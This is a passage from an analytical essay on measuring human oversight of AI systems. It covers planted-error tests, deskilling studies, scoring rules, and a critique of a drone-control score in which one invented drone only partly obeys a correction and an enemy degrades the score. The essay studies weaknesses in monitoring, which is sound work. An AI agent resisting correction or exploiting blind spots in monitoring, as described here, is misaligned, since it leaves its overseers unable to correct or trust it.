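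Deciding whether an answer counts as a failure takes judgement. In a second invented case, an engineer gets an odd benchmark result, reruns the test and reports only the second run. He cannot justify leaving out the first, and has not entered the problem in the bug tracker. He passes in the paper because he understands what he did, even though he reasoned badly about it. Another auditor might call his argument a meaningfully incorrect answer, which is a failure under the grading rules.

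The proposed pilot would require two auditors to agree on at least 90% of their ratings. This is a weak test if nearly everyone passes, because two auditors who each passed 95% of topics at random would agree 90.5% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues concede that a pilot without failures could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audit doesn't detect ignorance. The company could distinguish the two by adapting the planted-error method: it could send in a few engineers who had never worked on the project, without telling the auditors, and see whether they passed.

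Teams will probably prepare for audits, because the general topics are predictable and a failure stops a release. Short notice and unscripted questions make this harder, though an AI system can write a good briefing overnight. Cramming teaches staff more about the audited work, but the result then no longer represents the unaudited work. If a team poorly understands 30% of its work, and cramming lets it pass two-thirds of the audits it would have failed, the audits would show a failure rate of 10%. Auditors could estimate this effect by randomly varying how much notice they give and comparing pass rates. Some preparation is welcome, however, because staff who expect an audit may study their work before they approve it. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which the paper cites, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

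### Comments per line of code

To show why audits are needed, Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183%, from about 6,300 lines to 17,700. The median rose by 202% for those with detectable AI use and by 132% for the rest, some of whom probably used AI undetected.

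Human reviewers' comments did not keep pace.

| Source of the code | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no trace of AI | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary accounts, traces of AI | – | 1.4 |
| "Fleet operators" | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The last row covers 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. The paper associates them with automation but identified them by volume alone, without checking how they produced their code. During the later period, people commented on lines of code in only 3–7% of these accounts' pull requests, compared with 20–26% for everyone else.

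Much of the fall in comments per line reflects larger pull requests. The published totals imply that the average reviewed pull request without traces of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the comments on it fell from about 1.45 to 1.13. Comments per pull request fell by only 22%, although comments per line halved. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which nobody would normally discuss. If such files became more common, comments per line would fall even if people read the rest just as carefully.

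Comment counts also leave out silent reading, conversations held elsewhere and, in this study, the summary that a reviewer writes at the end. A suggestion to rename a variable counts as much as the discovery of a security hole. If an automated reviewer has already dealt with variable names, people may comment less while contributing just as much. A reviewer's comments do not show whether the author understood the code, either. Bodkin and colleagues reasonably propose using such counts only to decide where to look more closely.

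### Can anyone locate a minimum level of understanding?

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people's results with AI can improve while their ability to explain, check or correct the work declines. They propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least understanding that people must keep for their oversight to be more than a formality. Organisations would regularly test people without AI and act when their understanding fell below this threshold.

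Such a threshold may be hard to find in data. Suppose the insurer gives its reviewers a written test and compares their scores with the share of planted errors they catch.

| Test score | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 50% | 55% |
| 60% | 64% |
| 70% | 73% |
| 80% | 82% |

For each ten-point increase in test score, reviewers catch nine percentage points more of the errors, and there is no score below which detection drops sharply. The insurer can still set a pass mark of 70% if it needs reviewers to catch about 73% of errors, but that mark depends on how many missed errors it will accept and would have to change if an update made the errors harder to spot. The comparison also doesn't prove that teaching people to score higher would make them catch more errors, since careful people may do well at both.

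Sharp thresholds are more likely for particular facts. An operator who does not know that the stop command leaves queued payments running will mishandle every emergency that requires stopping those payments, even if she scores 95% on the rest of the test. An organisation can list such facts and require operators to know all of them, whatever their total score.

Regulators already license some workers, such as nuclear reactor operators, by testing what they know. Bodkin and colleagues point out that these operators run machines based on well-understood principles, whereas even the developers of advanced AI systems cannot fully explain how those systems behave. Passing a similar test can therefore show that AI overseers know what is currently knowable, but that may not be enough.

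### Testing people without the AI

If a reviewer can no longer assess a claim by herself, she has little basis for judging the AI's assessment. To find out, the insurer could give its reviewers 50 old claims with known answers and no recommendations, and repeat the test every six months with new files of similar difficulty. Scores may also change for other reasons, such as new policy rules, so it needs a comparison group that still works without the AI:

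effect of the AI on skill ≈ (change in the group with AI) − (change in the group without)

Suppose the first group's accuracy falls from 88% to 80% and the second's from 88% to 87%. The estimated effect is then a loss of seven percentage points. For a single reviewer, an eight-point fall on 50 claims is only slightly more than one standard error and could easily be chance. With 12 reviewers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the loss would run from about one to 13 points, and it would be wider if reviewers differed much in how their skills changed.

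Work done with the AI would not reveal this loss. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, argues that programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output whether they use AI to support their practice or to replace it. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest site that does not enforce any ban on AI, and linked them to two competitions that forbid AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns suggest that qualifying for these competitions separates the two kinds of user. But programmers choose how they practise, so those who qualified may have differed from the others from the start.

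The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. People used the AI more when access cost them less, and those who requested it did worse once it was gone. The first round measured how well people performed, but not how willing they were to persist with a hard puzzle.

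Random assignment removes this difficulty. In 2026 experiments cited by Bodkin and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and had not worked significantly faster. Developers who asked the AI for explanations tended to score better than those who let it write the code, but this comparison was not randomized because they chose their own approach.

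The experiment measured how well people learned something new in one short session. It cannot show that experienced people lose what they already know, or that the gap would last after months of using the library. It is most relevant to newcomers. If the insurer's next reviewers learn the job with recommendations already on the screen, they may never acquire A's ability to judge a claim. A test that measures only decline would miss this because these reviewers would have no earlier skill to lose.

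Evidence of decline among experienced people comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The researchers compared only procedures done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

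These figures differ from the insurer's detection rates because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma. If 40% did in both periods, the doctors found one in 71% of those patients before and 56% after. The study was not randomised, and the review notes that the season, the mix of patients or some other trend could have contributed. For the mix of patients to explain the whole fall, the share with a detectable adenoma would have had to drop by about a fifth, say from 40% to 32%. That is a large change for a few months, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, so some loss of skill or attention is plausible, though the study cannot show which. A doctor used to an on-screen marker may search less carefully without it but recover within days. Prospective studies can better settle such questions, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence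 in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later one with doctors of varying experience.

Some lost skills do not matter, so an office should test the skills that its reviewers would need to catch an error or take over. The insurer, for example, need not worry if its reviewers can no longer calculate a payment by hand, as long as they can tell when the amount is wrong and someone can do the sums during an outage.

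### Felt control and actual behaviour

It would be much easier to ask people whether they feel in control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* tested how well the answers match behaviour, using a driving simulator and 24 drivers. In each of eight automated drives, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist and would have hit him unless the driver intervened. In some drives, the person and the automation steered together throughout. In others, the driver took full control by turning the wheel hard enough. After each drive, participants rated their agreement from 1 to 10 with several statements, including one that they had had sufficient control.

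The researchers predicted 15 links between these ratings and the drivers' behavior, but confirmed only one. The more a driver and the automation pushed against each other on the wheel, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. The car did not understand anyone's intentions, because it followed a path recorded in advance. Drivers can apparently feel that a system understands them simply because it is easy to steer.

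Drivers who reacted later to the danger reported more control, the opposite of the prediction. Perhaps a late swerve feels more like control than a small early correction. Complacency is a less convincing explanation, because drivers felt more in control in the shared-steering drives, where they also reacted faster. The result may also be due to chance, which would produce about one significant result in 15 tests at the 5% level. This result (p = 0.014) would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests, while the confirmed link (p = 0.001) would. A study of 24 people can also miss weak relationships, so the other 13 links may exist.

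Reports of unease may be more informative than reports of comfort. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with 99 users of a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. In 13 of the 54 passages where drivers described feeling safe, the car had not driven as the driver wanted. All 37 passages about feeling unsafe involved such a mismatch. Some drivers felt safe when the car braked badly because they were ready to override it, a sensible reason that concerns their own reactions rather than the car. This comparison probably overstates the contrast, since the researchers judged both the feeling and the mismatch from the same remarks.

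### When people judge their own contribution well

Douer and Meyer found a closer match in experiments where students sorted factory items with the help of a red or green light. The students rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with the human share calculated from the students' decisions. A second experiment, with 30 students, added a light that was as sensitive as the good one but set so cautiously that it turned red for 80% of items.

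| Student's own sensitivity | Light | Measured human share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Poor | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Good | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Poor | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Good | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low (second experiment) | Good | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | Good but overcautious | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six rows, the correlation between measured share and felt contribution is 0.94. The students had favourable conditions for judging themselves because the screen showed them after every decision whether they had been right, which most reviewers rarely find out. Six averages can also correlate closely even if many individuals misjudge their own contribution, so the result doesn't show that an office can rely on one reviewer's self-assessment.

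In Douer and Meyer's statistical analysis, the students' opinion of the light explained more of how much they felt they had contributed than their measured share did. If that holds elsewhere, a supplier who persuades reviewers that its system is excellent could make them feel less responsible before they change how they work.

Ratings also depend on how the question is worded. Students with low sensitivity and a good light rated their own contribution at 2.5, but gave 4.3 to the statement that a human using the light remains responsible for the process. Both answers are reasonable, because a person can be accountable for a result she did little to produce. If the only survey question is "Do you feel responsible?", the answers won't show whether people mean their accountability or their contribution.

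Self-reports are most useful for facts that only the reviewer knows. The insurer could ask her whether she approved any recommendation last week that she thought was wrong, and why. She might answer that her supervisor dislikes reversals, which the insurer could not have learned from override rates or planted errors. The survey should be anonymous, since a reviewer who is afraid to reverse a recommendation will probably also be afraid to admit it.

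The insurer can also compare how many errors reviewers think they catch with how many they actually catch. Before announcing the results of a round of planted errors, it could ask each reviewer to estimate how many wrong recommendations in ten she catches. Two reviewers might both answer nine when one catches nine and the other catches four, and their answers alone would not reveal the difference.

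## Combining several measures into one score

The insurer could by now have many figures about its reviewers, including coverage, detection rates, test scores and the reviewers' own estimates. A director who has to choose between two offices, or decide whether to switch the system off, will probably want a single score. A contract can also set a minimum score, and software can act on the score when nobody has time to study the separate figures. Sahoo's proposal for governing military AI agents centres on such a score, and Sahoo wants states to standardise its inputs so that they can verify one another's compliance with treaties. But the same figures can give very different scores, depending on the rule for combining them.

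### Average, minimum and product

Suppose that 24% of the AI's errors reach careful review, as they would if the office picked its 240 daily checks at random. Reviewers notice 90% of the errors that reach them and act in time on 80% of those they notice. The system then obeys 99% of their corrections. Three common rules give:

average = (0.24 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.99) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.73

minimum = 0.24

product = 0.24 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.99 ≈ 0.17

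Of the day's 20 errors, 4.8 reach careful review. Reviewers notice 4.3 of those and act in time on 3.5, and the system carries out 3.4 corrections. That is 17% of the 20 errors, so the product of the measures estimates the share of errors that the office stops. A director who mistook the average of the measures for that share would think the office stopped nearly 15 errors a day.

Averaging the measures lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another, but a system that obeys every correction still does nothing about an error that nobody has read. Taking the minimum treats only the weakest measure as important. An error missed at one step never reaches the next, so the share of errors stopped cannot exceed the minimum, which makes it a useful upper limit. Multiplying the measures relies on the assumption that an error has to go through every step in turn before anyone corrects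 it.

| Change at the insurer | Average | Minimum | Product | Errors stopped (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 3.4 |
| 34% of errors reach careful review | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 4.8 |
| Reviewers notice 100% | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Reviewers act in time on only 40% | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.7 |
| The system obeys no corrections | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two changes each add ten percentage points to one measure, so they raise the average equally, although the first stops nearly four times as many additional errors as the second. The minimum stays at 0.24 even when reviewers slow down so much that the number of errors the office stops is halved.

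A manager can also raise the average while making oversight worse. If reviewers checked half as many claims and used the extra time to notice 99% of the errors in them and act in time on 95% of those, the average would rise to 0.76, but the number of errors stopped would fall to 2.2 a day. Different weights would not solve the problem. If coverage counted for 70% of the total and the other measures for 10% each, an office whose system applied no corrections would still score 0.34.

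### What the product requires

Manheim and Homewood suggest that organisations with no other quantitative way to evaluate their supervision multiply its coverage, detection and remediation rates. They call metrics for meaningful oversight rudimentary and offer this one as a simple start. For the insurer, it gives the same 0.17 if remediation requires both that someone acts in time and that the system complies (0.80 × 0.99).

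The calculation works only if the office measures each rate among the cases that passed the previous step. Suppose an analyst calculates the detection rate over all 20 errors, including those nobody read. Reviewers notice 4.3 of them, or about 22%. If she then multiplies by the 24% coverage, she counts the unread errors twice and gets a product of 0.04.

Coverage must also be measured as the share of errors checked, rather than the share of claims checked. When the office chose its 240 checks by risk score, they covered 75% of the errors, so the correct product would be 0.53. An analyst who used the share of claims checked would still get 0.17.

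Multiplying the rates also compounds their uncertainty. The 24% might come from an audit in which 12 of 50 errors had reached careful review, the 90% from 36 of 40 planted errors, the 80% from 16 of 20 noticed errors and the 99% from 99 of 100 corrections. The 95% confidence interval for the product would then run from about 10% to 30%. A more direct method would be to plant 200 errors before the office selects cases for review and follow each one to the end. If staff corrected 34 of them, the estimate would again be 17%, with an interval of about 12% to 23%, without combining rates from different tests.

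Even a correctly calculated product omits the harm reviewers do when they reverse correct recommendations. If they reversed the recommendation on every claim they read, they would catch every error among those claims and raise the product to 0.19, but they would also reverse about 235 correct recommendations a day. The office needs to report these false alarms alongside the product.

### The Control Quality Score

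Sahoo's Control Quality Score, published in March 2026, covers AI agents that interpret orders, plan and coordinate with one another. It has six inputs, each running from 0 to 1, and uses the minimum rule, so the lowest input is the score.

| Input | Formula | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 1 − average distance between what operators meant and what the agent understood | 0.7 |
| Correction | Correction impact ratio ÷ target ratio, capped at 1 | 0.6 |
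| Belief | 1 − largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence ÷ largest tolerable gap | 0.6 |
| Budget | 1 − irreversibility used ÷ irreversibility budget | 0.3 |
| Contact | 1 − time since the last confirmed status briefing ÷ longest tolerable time | 0.5 |
| Coherence | Share of agents that obeyed the latest test command and are following their latest confirmed orders | 0.7 |

The score then determines how much freedom the agents have. Above 0.8 they operate normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8 the commander increases briefings and test commands. Between 0.4 and 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions, and between 0.2 and 0.4 they may only protect themselves and hold position unless a person authorises each further action. Below 0.2 they enter a safe state, for example by returning to base. Software outside the agents' control enforces these limits, so an agent cannot reason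 its way around them. Any incident with a score below 0.6 also leads to a mandatory review.

Sahoo illustrates the score with the invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing and an enemy feeds them false sensor data. These are the six inputs as the mission unfolds:

| Minute | Interpretation | Correction | Belief | Budget | Contact | Coherence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
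| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

At minute 23, three drones have accepted the false data, though the commander has not. By minute 28 she has told them to disregard it, but one drone only partly complies. The score falls below 0.6, so the whole group may take only reversible actions. She then resets that drone's disputed beliefs to a neutral starting point, and it rebuilds them from sources she has verified. At minute 45 the score is back at 0.86, normal operations resume, and a routine briefing follows.

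### A second weakness leaves the score unchanged

At minute 28 the score is 0.58 because the belief input is 0.58. It would still have been 0.58 if the third drone had obeyed perfectly and the correction input had stayed at 0.90. These values do not support Sahoo's statement that the score "reflected the compound effect" when the two inputs fell together.

The commander might notice one drone's disobedience on the dashboard, which shows all six inputs, but the dashboard would not alert her to it. The drone's correction impact ratio is 0.4, which is too low for certification, but dividing it by the target of 0.6 gives 0.67, which is too high to trigger an alert. The coherence input stays at 1.00, although it should have fallen to 0.88 because only seven of the eight drones are following orders.

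The target ratio also seems to change during the mission. At minutes 0 and 33 the correction input equals the ratio, which implies a target of 1. If the target had also been 1 at minute 28, the input and the score would both have been 0.40, at the very edge of the next level of restriction. The choice of target can therefore affect the score as much as the drone's behavior does.

The score's recovery to 0.86 at minute 45 is also puzzling, because the budget input is 0.71 at minute 33 and the irreversibility that a drone has already used cannot decrease. The score could recover this far only if the commander added to the budget or reset the count, which Sahoo's framework allows but the scenario does not mention. A drone with 0.71 of a budget of 5.0 left has used 1.45, so the budget would have to be raised above 10 for the fraction left to reach 0.86. The score would then improve because the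 commander had allowed the drones to take more irreversible actions.

Multiplying the inputs would make the score respond to a second weakness. The product falls from 0.81 at the start to 0.20 at minute 28, and would have been 0.27 if the third drone had obeyed. The insurer's rates can be multiplied to give a share of errors because they describe the same errors at successive steps. But 0.20 would not be a share of anything, because an unused budget and a recent briefing are not steps that an error passes through.

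The minimum rule is easier to defend as an alarm, because one severe failure can be reason enough to restrict the drones. But it still requires a given value to be equally worrying on every input, and Sahoo's alert lines, which range from 0.3 to 0.7, suggest that it isn't. A drone that has used 2.1 of its 5.0 budget has 0.58 of it left. That is nearly twice the alert line for this input, but it still brings the score below 0.6 and restricts the whole group.

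### Agreement with a mistaken machine

The belief input has a more serious flaw, because it measures whether the operator and the agent agree, and they can agree on something false. At minute 23 it is 0.64 because the drones are much more confident than the commander that there is a target at the crossing. If the same false data had persuaded her too, and the gap had shrunk to its starting size, the belief input would have returned to 0.95. The lowest of the six inputs would then have been contact, at 0.85, and the drones would have continued normal operations.

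The enemy's deception would have worked better than in the original scenario, and the score would have been higher. The commander would also have had no reason to issue the correction that exposed the third drone's resistance.

The same could happen at the insurer. If the AI is 95% confident that a storm damaged a roof and a reviewer is 40% confident, the gap is 0.55. The reviewer can close it by phoning the builder and showing the AI that it was wrong or, more quickly, by giving in to the AI's confident recommendation, which is automation bias.

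A large gap is still useful because it shows a commander where she and the system disagree. Sahoo also proposes that agents present their evidence and record the source of each belief, which could help the commander find a false source. The input would be more informative if she recorded her own assessment before seeing the agent's. That would not help if she had relied on the same false sensor, so someone also needs to compare past assessments with the ground truth.

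### Limits and the case for continuous measurement

Nobody has calibrated the six inputs on real operations, which Sahoo lists first among the proposal's limitations. Without calibration, a commander cannot know whether operations scoring 0.58 go wrong more often than operations scoring 0.71. A more basic problem is that the paper explains how to measure the interpretation input before deployment but not during the mission, when it changes from minute to minute. In the pre-deployment test, operators write down what each instruction means, and testers compare that with what the agent understood.

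Sahoo also warns that the extra briefings and alerts could overload operators, and suggests investigating whether AI could handle routine monitoring. If it did, someone would have to oversee the monitoring AI.

An enemy could also deliberately lower the score to restrict the drones, an attack Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". The minimum rule makes this easier because the enemy needs to damage only one input. If false data pushed the belief input from 0.95 to 0.35 at the start of the mission, the average would fall only from 0.97 to 0.87, but the minimum would fall to 0.35 and the drones could do little more than hold position. Sahoo proposes keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved ranges. This would make it harder for an enemy to aim for a particular level, but the enemy could still cause a large drop.

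The case for measuring control continuously is stronger than the case for this particular score. Sahoo would ask how good human control is at the moment and whether that is enough for the task, rather than treat control as something a system either has or lacks. An agent might have a correction impact ratio of 0.95 in tests before deployment and 0.4 after hours of working with false data. A certificate from the earlier test would still be formally valid, and only a measurement during the operation would reveal the change. Commanders could get the same benefit by acting on each input separately, without combining them.

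### Scales that measure autonomy

Some single scores that people take for measures of oversight measure how much of the work the AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes the definition of "leads" as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a human supervises, corrects and approves.

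Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5. Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages, and its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

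Even an accurate rating would not show how much oversight remains. The insurer's AI completes most of each claim and a person approves the result, so an assessor could reasonably rate it AL4 whether every reviewer were like A, who catches 90% of errors, or like B, who doesn't read the files. The AL4 definition gives the human a supervising role, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that it does not require the human to understand the work.

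Autonomy and oversight can also rise together. A company might let AI write most of its code and move the engineers who used to write it to careful checking. Another might automate the same share and dismiss the engineers it replaced. Both would report the same level of autonomy. Depending on how an index weights tasks, it can also rise while people do as much work as before. If an AI led 10 of 1,000 tasks in February and took on 338 extra tasks by August, the AI-led share would rise from 1% to 26% while people still led the other 990.

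Manheim and Homewood trace many criticisms of autonomy scales to the idea of a single loop that a person is either inside or outside. The scales describe who decides and who acts, but not how well people understand the situation. A reviewer who approves every claim is inside the loop even if she doesn't know what kinds of mistakes the system makes.

Anthropic reported the oversight of its AI agents separately from its index, which it did not present as a measure of oversight. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists coverage, latency and escalation rate as the three variables for that oversight. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every agent action before it takes effect, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more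 automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

The 100% coverage figure therefore describes review by a machine. People see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts through this channel, though staff also supervise agents during their own work. The block rate is ambiguous in the same way as an override rate, and only a test with known bad actions could resolve the ambiguity. Still, reporting the figures separately lets readers ask these questions, which a combined "oversight score" close to 100% would have discouraged.

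People may also confuse the speed of AI development with a loss of control. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the nonprofit METR studied Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and found that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can check little of the reasoning. Faster development probably increases the demand for oversight, but determining whether the oversight gap has grown would also require measuring how much oversight the company achieves.

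### Maturity models

A maturity model grades an organisation's procedures by level. Manheim and Homewood adapt one from Microsoft for supervising AI. At level 1, teams do not define their risks and publish nothing about their controls. At level 3, they map risks and supervision methods correctly and publicly, but do not monitor every important risk. At level 5, they have measures against all the appropriate risks, document them publicly before even internal use, and watch for new risks.

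Such a model can help an organisation find missing procedures, but it does not measure whether procedures work. Even if all its reviewers were like B, the insurer could publish a complete list of risks, assign a reviewer to each and schedule regular reassessments. Manheim and Homewood partly guard against this by asking organisations to argue that their methods are sufficient for the risk, but they also suggest that the model alone can serve as an evaluation tool. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, has a similar limit because its audits establish whether management processes exist but not whether staff understand the system.

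The levels are also ranks, so arithmetic on them means little. An insurer at level 5 for payments and level 1 for refusals is not at level 3 overall. Families whose valid claims it refuses don't benefit from its careful payment procedures.

### When to keep the measures separate

A combined score is useful when its inputs are successive steps that the same errors pass through, because their product is then the share of errors stopped. But two offices with the same score may need different remedies, so anyone deciding what to fix needs the separate rates. The insurer stops 17% of errors because most of them never reach careful review. A second office could also stop 17% if it sent every error to a reviewer, noticed 22% of them and matched the insurer on the last two steps. The insurer needs more reviewers or a better way to choose cases, while the second office needs better training, clearer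 files or more time per claim.

Separate measures are also better when there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. A board may have no principled way to decide how many minutes of detection latency should count the same as one percentage point of false alarms, and a weighted total would hide that choice in a formula. Separation matters even more when managers' pay depends on the result, because they can improve a total by working on whichever part is easiest to improve.

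The organisation can instead set a minimum standard for each measure. The insurer might require that reviewers catch at least 80% of planted errors, reverse no more than 2% of correct recommendations and stop every test fault before the bank's recall period ends. A failure on any one would require action, much as under the minimum rule, but the insurer would not have to convert percentages and minutes to a common scale. If two measures failed at once, the report would show both.

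## Building a measurement programme that holds up in practice

Minimum standards only help if the insurer can tell whether it meets them. A measurement programme should begin with the harm that oversight ought to prevent, because different harms need different tests. A wrongful refusal hurts one family, and a reviewer can find it by reading one file. If the model refuses slightly too many valid claims from one district, each refusal may look reasonable and the pattern appears only in the totals. Langer and colleagues report that a working group on recruitment at the Dagstuhl seminar also separated risks to individuals from aggregate risks such as long-term discrimination. The insurer can test for individual harms with planted errors, but to find aggregate harms it has to compare wrongful refusals between districts.

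The next step is to choose a measure for each link in the chain from case to correction. For mistakes on single claims, the plan might look like this:

| Link | Measure | Standard | Action if the office misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case reaches a person | Share of errors, planted before the office selects files, that get a careful check | 75% | Change the selection or add reviewers |
| She notices and judges rightly | Planted errors caught | 80% | Give each reviewer fewer files until a new test succeeds |
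| She leaves correct cases alone | Correct recommendations reversed | At most 2% | Clarify the rules and retrain |
| She has authority | Justified reversals that a supervisor cancelled | None | Report to the board |
| She acts in time | Test faults stopped before the bank's recall period ends | All | Hold night payments until morning |
| The system complies | Corrections still in force a week later | All of 100 sampled | Suspend updates |

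Someone responsible for the customers should choose the figures in the third column and explain the choice. Statistics can't determine these figures because, as Langer and colleagues note, any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement.

The insurer then has to establish ground truth. Lijo defines a defect as anything the task's owner would send back, and has an auditor look for defects without knowing whether AI helped with the work. Auditors may still disagree. If two assessors separately judge the same 500 claims and differ on 15, they disagree on more claims than the ten that an AI with a 2% error rate would get wrong. A third assessor can settle some of these cases. The insurer should set the rest aside as arguable and publish how many there are, because otherwise it could lower its error rate by deciding every doubtful case in its own favour.

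### How many planted errors are enough

The number of tests depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a detection rate of about h to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the insurer needs roughly

n = 1.96² × h × (1 − h) ÷ m²

planted errors. For a detection rate near 90% and a margin of five percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or about 138. At five a day, the test takes 28 working days. A margin of 2.5 points would take four times as many errors, and a detection rate nearer 70% would take 323 for the original margin.

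The insurer's reviewers have time to check only 240 of each day's 1,000 claims carefully. If the office picks those 240 at random, they contain about five natural errors. Planting five more each day doubles the error rate that reviewers meet, from 2% to 4%, and may make them more alert than usual. One planted error a day would raise the rate only to 2.4%, but the test would then take 138 working days, more than six months. An office with 20 reviewers can spread the same 138 errors much more thinly.

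The test should also run under the normal workload. If twice as many claims arrive on Mondays as on Fridays, twice as many planted errors should arrive on Mondays, and the test should continue in the week after a storm. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective article without new data, also calls for measurements that follow a system over time under realistic working conditions.

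### Breaking the result down

An overall detection rate can be high even when reviewers miss many of the most severe errors. Suppose reviewers catch 124 of the 138 planted errors, or 90%, including 114 of the 120 minor ones but only 10 of the 18 that would have left a family unable to repair its home. The detection rate for severe errors is then 56%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 34% to 75%. To measure this rate as precisely as the overall one, the insurer would need well over a hundred severe errors. It can plant them more often than they occur naturally and weight the results to correct for this, but reviewers may then come to expect them.

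The same arithmetic limits what the insurer can learn about each reviewer. If it tested reviewers with 20 planted errors and disciplined everyone who caught fewer than 17, it would punish about 13% of reviewers as good as A, who catches 90% in the long run. Twenty errors are too few to rank reviewers who read the files, but they are enough to identify someone who doesn't, such as Reviewer B, who catches about 3% and would probably find one or none.

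The insurer should also compare results between groups of customers. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices, especially if the system works badly for a particular group. It recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

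### Deciding in advance and testing again

Before the test, the insurer should write down what action each result will lead to. Suppose reviewers catch 113 of 138 planted errors, or 82%. A manager could report this as meeting the office's 80% standard even though the confidence interval extends down to about 75%. To be reasonably sure, the insurer could require the whole interval to lie above 80%, which means catching at least 120 errors. Reviewers who truly catch 90% would pass this test about nine times in ten, and reviewers who catch 80% about one time in 40. The second group would pass more often if managers could repeat a failed test and report only the best round, so the insurer has to count every round.

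A result applies only to the conditions under which the office obtained it, so the insurer should test again after a change to the model, the staff or the volume of claims. Some changes are easy to overlook, such as a new rule that lets the system pay larger claims without approval. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies keep a list of the actions their systems may take at each level of human approval, including none. The insurer could keep a similar list and test again whenever the list changes.

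Frequent updates make this hard. If the supplier changes the model every month, the result of a 28-working-day test will be out of date before the test ends. A quick check with 40 planted errors would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. It would reveal a fall from 90% to 60% but could easily miss a fall to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, the insurer would need about 200 planted errors before the update and 200 after it. Asking the supplier for fewer updates may take less work than testing on that scale.

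### Clean audits and rare disasters

Audits that find no errors also support only a limited conclusion. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of about

q < 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the insurer audits 300 finished decisions and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. Even if all 100 corrections in the plan above are in force, the true failure rate could still be 3%.

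Lijo uses the rule to work out when a person can stop checking an AI's drafts. In one example, a missed error takes ten hours to fix, and checking is worthwhile unless the AI's error rate is below about 0.85%. Showing that the rate is that low requires auditing 352 drafts and finding no errors.

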